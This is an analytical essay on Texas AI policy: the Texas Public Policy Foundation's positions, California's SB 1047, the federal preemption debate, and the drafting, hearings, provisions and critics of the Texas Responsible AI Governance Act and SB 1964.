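They were more sceptical of the idea that machines might turn on people. They complained that films such as *The Terminator* had left many viewers with a basic misunderstanding of AI and "a fear of a hypothetical future". They did not discuss whether people could control strong AI when they explained it. Yet they ended their healthcare chapter by remarking that the sectors where AI could do most good also "run the greatest risk of driving humanity to extinction". They had just mentioned brain implants but did not explain how medical AI could kill everyone, so it is hard to know how literally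 they meant this.

Whiting and Dunmoyer wrote that California's SB 1047 would have required developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to show that a model had no hazardous capabilities before starting to train it. However, they also wrote that a model without such a finding would need a means of complete shutdown, which suggests that developers could have trained it anyway.

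The 2024 paper reported critics' objections to the bill's cost, its definitions and its possible effect on open-source AI, but none of the supporters' reasons for backing it. Its discussion of the bill also didn't say what a state should do about a model that proved hazardous. The 2023 commentary in The Cannon Online came closer to the supporters' concerns, warning that competition could lead developers to neglect safety checks in a "race to the bottom".

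### California and federal preemption

Dunmoyer had already contrasted Texas with California in June 2024, when he told KTRH that states like California "want to move fast and break things". He said California was writing diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility into AI systems, while Texas was trying to lead in innovation and still protect humanity. He also said Texas would promote training data "reflective of truth".

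His example was Gemini, which according to KTRH had refused to produce images of white people. But Google was responsible for Gemini's behaviour, and nothing in the interview connects it to a California law. In the paper, he and Whiting used Gemini to make a better point, that Google's published commitment to avoid unfair bias had not prevented this behaviour. Dunmoyer's aim for training data also fits poorly with light-touch regulation, because a state that enforced it would have to decide what was true.

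California's governor vetoed SB 1047 later that year, but the bill was still TPPF's main example of bad regulation in May 2025. By then Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws as part of its budget bill. Better Tech for Tomorrow responded with an unsigned TPPF position paper, *state AI policy preemption* (2025). The paper gives TPPF's view, which Dunmoyer may not have shared in every detail, although he had been directing the campaign.

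TPPF agreed with the moratorium's supporters that California and Colorado were overregulating the industry and helping China. But it objected that the moratorium would also block Texas, which was about to send two AI bills to the governor. It therefore asked for "a more tailored approach" that would restrain California but spare states whose laws followed the Trump administration's aims.

In 2024, Whiting and Dunmoyer had defended state regulation because Congress was failing to act, but TPPF now wanted Congress to stop some states from regulating and let others continue. TPPF still preferred light rules, but its support for state power now depended more openly on how a state used it. A federal law could hardly use agreement with a president's aims as a legal test. A more workable law would follow TPPF's own comparison of the two states, blocking requirements for testing and licensing before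 release while allowing bans on AI built for specified harmful purposes.

Others in Texas shared TPPF's concern about the moratorium. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported in June that state and AI leaders feared the threatened loss of federal funds would limit what legislators could do. A commentary on Mondaq noted with approval that Congress dropped the proposal before passing the budget bill.

President Trump revived the idea in November 2025, when he called for a single federal standard, and issued an executive order on the subject a month later. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a nationwide framework, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). TPPF's 2025 position does not rule out support for such a law. TPPF had offered Texas as a model "in lieu of a comprehensive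 national AI framework", which suggests it objected less to national rules than to a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them.

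## Testimony on the Texas AI bills of 2025

Dunmoyer testified for two AI bills in the 2025 session. HB 149 became the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which bans certain harmful uses of AI. SB 1964 dealt with government use of AI. TRAIGA was much more controversial, and Representative Giovanni Capriglione had to rewrite it.

### From HB 1709 to HB 149

Capriglione filed the first version, HB 1709, on 23 December 2024, according to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). It mainly concerned "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that was the most important factor in a decision about a person's job, home, loan, insurance, medical care or similar interest.

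As filed, HB 1709, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, would have placed duties on those who made, sold or used certain AI systems, with an exemption for small businesses. A large landlord that let software choose its tenants, for example, would have had to study every year whether the software might discriminate unlawfully, and again within 90 days of any deliberate change that raised the risk. It would also have had to tell applicants that AI might decide their case and which factors it would use. The software's developer would have had to give the landlord a written report on the system's known risks and limits. If the software did not comply with the bill, the landlord would have had to stop using it.

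Pluribus News reported that this version borrowed heavily from Colorado's AI law. Two dozen people from free-market groups had already opposed a draft in R Street's letter, *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. They warned that compliance costs would hurt small companies and open-source projects, and they recommended Utah's lighter law as a model. After the bill was filed, Meyer (2025) reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* that critics feared it would "stall" American progress in AI. HB 1709 never reached a House committee, according to The Texas Tribune.

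Neither TPPF nor Dunmoyer appears to have taken a public position on HB 1709, and nobody from TPPF signed the letter. Capriglione had joined a TPPF panel on AI policy that November, where he said that people's "red lines" sometimes contradicted one another, as Cacciatore reported for Texas Scorecard. His appearance does not show that TPPF supported his bill.

In their 2024 paper, Whiting and Dunmoyer called for light-touch regulation but also praised New York's audit and disclosure rules for employers. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's position was clearer in May 2025, when it criticised "onerous pre-deployment, testing, and licensing requirements". HB 1709 would have made companies assess the risks of discrimination before they deployed a high-risk system.

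Capriglione filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025 without the duties on high-risk systems. He later told the International Association of Privacy Professionals that Colorado regulated high-risk uses of AI, while Texas aimed to prevent and respond to harm from its misuse.

### The provisions of TRAIGA

The final version of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has almost the same broad definition of AI as the OECD's. The breadth matters less here than it would have in HB 1709, because TRAIGA leaves most uses of AI alone. It forbids anyone to:

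- develop or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or other self-harm, violence or crime;
- develop or deploy AI with the sole intent of violating someone's rights under the US Constitution;
- develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group; or
- develop or distribute AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes, or intentionally offer a system that describes sexual conduct in text while imitating a child.

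Two more bans apply only to government bodies, which may not use AI for "social scoring", meaning rating people by their behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to unfair treatment or violate their rights. They also may not use AI to identify a person from biometric data, or from images gathered online, if the person has not consented and collecting the material would violate their rights.

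TRAIGA requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and healthcare providers to tell patients when AI is used in their treatment. Whiting and Dunmoyer had recommended the healthcare disclosure in 2024, but they had also wanted patients to give informed consent, which TRAIGA does not require.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation a company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't. A continuing violation carries a penalty of up to $40,000 a day. If a court finds a licensed professional or business in violation, the licensing agency can add its own sanctions, but only on the attorney general's recommendation.

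TRAIGA also creates a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI for up to 36 months without certain licences and with some rules suspended. The Department of Information Resources runs it and can extend a test for good cause. TRAIGA's own bans still apply to participants. The idea for the sandbox came from a legislative committee on AI, according to the Tribune. A seven-member advisory council can recommend changes to the sandbox and to state law but can't make binding rules.

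Finally, TRAIGA overrides any city or county regulation of AI use. TPPF had proposed banning such local rules the year before.

### The hearings on HB 149

A House committee chaired by Capriglione heard the bill on 26 March, 12 days after he filed it. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List HB 149* (2025) lists seven speakers. Dunmoyer, Tanner Jones of the advocacy group Cicero Action and one person with no listed organisation supported the bill. James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, opposed it.

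TechNet, the Texas Association of Business and the Insurance Council of Texas were neutral. TechNet and the business association had supported HB 4, the data privacy bill, in 2023, so Dunmoyer had less industry support this time, even though Capriglione had removed the duties that companies disliked most. The committee approved an amended bill by 13 votes to none on 2 April, according to its minutes (Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, 2025).

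Only two people, Dunmoyer and Dominic Cruciani, spoke for HB 149 at the Senate hearing on 1 May, according to that chamber's list, also titled *Witness List HB 149* (2025). The list links Dunmoyer to TPPF but shows Cruciani as representing himself. Cruciani was with TPPF's Liberty Leadership Council, however, and TPPF promoted a video of his testimony. He said the bill "installs a new sheriff in this digital town", and Dunmoyer used nearly the same phrase with the Tribune.

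Nobody registered against the bill at the Senate hearing. Americans for Prosperity had moved from opposition to neutrality, and TechNet and the business association remained neutral.

TPPF does not appear to have published written testimony by Dunmoyer on HB 149. The Senate list includes written submissions from Cruciani and the business association but none from him. TPPF posted videos of his House and Senate appearances, but its captions only describe the bill. The best written sources for his arguments are press reports and a TPPF press release.

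In the Senate, Dunmoyer gave his "strong support" and said that businesses were leaving states that had "moved fast and broke things legislatively", according to a Texas Scorecard report in The Dallas Express. He told the Tribune that HB 149 was aimed at "compliance rather than punishment" and would protect companies from "a litigious hellscape". In a press release on 23 April, the foundation also promised regulatory certainty and protection from expensive lawsuits, and Dunmoyer called the bill a "light touch framework" with "clear rules of the road".

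He also said in the press release, without giving figures, that more AI businesses were moving to Texas than to any other state. Those companies had moved before HB 149 became law, so their decisions may show that Texas was already attractive, but they can't show that it needed the bill.

The House passed HB 149 on 23 April by 146 votes to 3. The Senate passed an amended version unanimously on 23 May, and the House accepted the changes a week later by 121 votes to 17.

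### Regulatory certainty and protection from lawsuits

TRAIGA gives companies much of the certainty that Dunmoyer promised about penalties. Before suing, the attorney general must tell a company which provisions it has broken and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the repair and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general can't sue. A court must also presume that the company took reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise.

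Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, argued that TRAIGA bans only a few intentional harms but expands the state's power to investigate. The law's text supports this. After a single complaint through the official website, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limits and safeguards. HB 1709 would have made many companies put much of this information in an annual assessment. Under TRAIGA, a company may never have to produce it, but can't know that in advance.

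Some boundaries of the bans are also unclear. Before the bill passed, the Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL) worried about its vague reference to groups protected by "state or federal civil rights laws". An attorney general who disliked a business, it thought, could use this wording as a pretext for a case against it, although the TCJL admitted this concern might be exaggerated. The final law keeps the wording but requires both an intent to discriminate and a breach of existing law, which should make a weak case harder to win.

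The promised protection from lawsuits is only partial. Nobody can bring a private suit under TRAIGA, but people can still sue under other laws. For example, a tenant whom a landlord's software rejected because of race could still sue for housing discrimination.

The attorney general can also use older laws. On 23 October 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state alleged that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Kite (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, reported that the state also accused the company of deceptively marketing ChatGPT's safety.

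The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate at the time. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, whose companies compete with OpenAI, was funding that campaign. This helps explain why a business might be nervous about a law that a single elected official enforces, though it doesn't mean that his case against OpenAI lacks merit.

By 2025 Dunmoyer was praising a bill with no private suits and a longer cure period with no end date, a large change from the privacy proposal of 2022. The earlier proposal allowed suits only over certain breaches of sensitive data, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But the property argument for those suits seems to apply equally to a company that uses AI to misuse someone's face or voice.

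### Critics who thought the law went too far

Americans for Prosperity had opposed HB 1709 and liked HB 149 better. In written testimony to the House committee, Czerniawski (2025) thanked Capriglione for removing "onerous and problematic provisions". His main remaining objection was that the bill treated political viewpoint as a protected characteristic and restricted how social media companies could use AI to moderate posts. He argued that this violated the companies' right to free speech and would make taxpayers pay to defend the law in court.

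The objection, though serious, does not apply to the law that passed. The final text has no rule on content moderation and does not list political viewpoint as a protected characteristic. It protects a belief only if another civil rights law already does.

NetChoice, a trade group for online companies, made the same complaint about moderation. It also argued that the bill's unclear definition of "intent" would make developers liable when users prompted their systems to produce something illegal. TRAIGA still doesn't define intent, but it bars courts from holding a company liable because another person used its system in a prohibited way. NetChoice's third objection, that HB 149 would add to a patchwork of state laws, still stands, because TRAIGA prevents a patchwork only within Texas.

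A third critic, Texas Policy Research, had advised legislators to vote against HB 149 unless they changed it substantially. It repeated its case in 2026 in *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, warning of costs to taxpayers and a compliance burden that would favour large companies over start-ups.

The point about cost is stronger. The state's budget office expected the bill to cost more than $25 million in its first two years and over $10 million a year after that, and to require about 20 new employees. Twelve of them would work for the attorney general, according to the Tribune. The state would need this money and staff even if the law were light-touch for companies. TPPF's press release did not mention these costs.

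The point about compliance is weaker, because outside the sandbox TRAIGA doesn't require companies to file regular reports, carry out audits or obtain a licence for their AI. Start-ups would have had more reason to worry about HB 1709, although it exempted small businesses.

### Critics who wanted more protection

Kevin Welch, president of EFF-Austin, told the Tribune that he liked the bill's focus on "real harms" instead of science fiction, but he thought people's rights would mean little unless they could sue. Dunmoyer pointed to the new complaints website, where Texans could ask the attorney general to investigate. But the attorney general doesn't have to investigate a complaint, and if the office takes no action, the person who complained can't sue under TRAIGA.

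The Austin Chronicle criticised the law for punishing bad intent and not harm, which is broadly accurate. Suppose a landlord's software rejects qualified tenants of one race far more often because it learned from biased records. HB 1709 would have required the landlord to look for the problem. Under TRAIGA, unequal results alone do not prove discrimination, so the attorney general probably could not use the law against a landlord who never checks. The bans that require "sole intent" are narrower still, since a developer could escape them by showing that the system also had a lawful purpose. TPPF presented sole intent as the general test in its May paper, but the Act applies it only to constitutional rights and to illegal sexual images.

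Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed told senators that regulators might not notice bad practices in the sandbox until they had already hurt people, and suggested letting the advisory council examine participants. The final law didn't give the council this power, so the council depends largely on what companies and other agencies tell it. Participants must report every three months on their system's performance, its risks and feedback from users, and the council can recommend removing a participant whose system is dangerous.

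The Chronicle also objected that the law prevents cities from acting while data centres use up their water and electricity. TRAIGA bars local rules on the *use* of AI, but it does not cover water rates or where a company may build. Whether a city can charge data centres more for water depends on other state laws.

The ban is a greater obstacle to a city that wants to regulate, for example, how local employers use AI. Austin focused instead on its own workplace, telling its city manager in December 2025 to write standards for human oversight and to consult the employees' union before AI changed anyone's job. Read literally, the ban could apply even to some of these internal rules, because it covers any local "resolution" or "rule" on the use of AI. San Antonio nevertheless registered in favour of the bill at the Senate hearing, as Dallas had in the House.

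### SB 1964 and government use of AI

Senator Tan Parker's SB 1964 set rules for how state and local governments buy, develop and use AI. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis S.B. 1964* (2025) says that existing law did not do enough to ensure transparency and accountability or to protect people's rights when agencies used these systems. TPPF presented SB 1964 as the public-sector counterpart to HB 149, although HB 149 also restricts government. TPPF said both bills would encourage agencies to use AI against fraud and waste.

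Dunmoyer was the only person to speak for SB 1964 at its Senate hearing on 3 April, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List SB 1964* (2025). TechNet spoke without taking a side, and Cicero Action registered support. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's video page, *David Dunmoyer testifies in support of SB 1964*, describes the bill in almost the same words as the Senate's analysis and does not give his reasons for supporting it.

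His colleague Greyson Gee, a policy analyst, testified for TPPF at the House hearing on 7 May, as the House's *Witness List SB 1964* (2025) shows. A witness from the AI Innovation Association also supported the bill, and the City of Austin registered in favour. Nobody registered against it in either chamber. The House committee approved a revised version on 16 May, according to FastDemocracy, and the Legislature later passed the bill.

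### TRAIGA in force

Governor Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025. In a message filed with the Texas Legislature's text of the Act, he noted that the ten-year moratorium then before Congress could cost Texas federal funds. He signed because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say", and said he would tell state agencies to protect the funding if the moratorium passed. Until Congress dropped the moratorium, the certainty Dunmoyer had promised depended on whether it passed.

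TRAIGA took effect on 1 January 2026, but the attorney general had until 1 September to open the complaints website. The attorney general can use the law's special power to demand information only after someone files a complaint there, so Dunmoyer's "new sheriff" could have lacked one of the main enforcement tools for the first eight months. State agencies may also postpone any duty under the Act that the Legislature hasn't funded.

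It is unclear whether the attorney general has brought a case under TRAIGA. The next regular session in which legislators can amend the act opens in January 2027.
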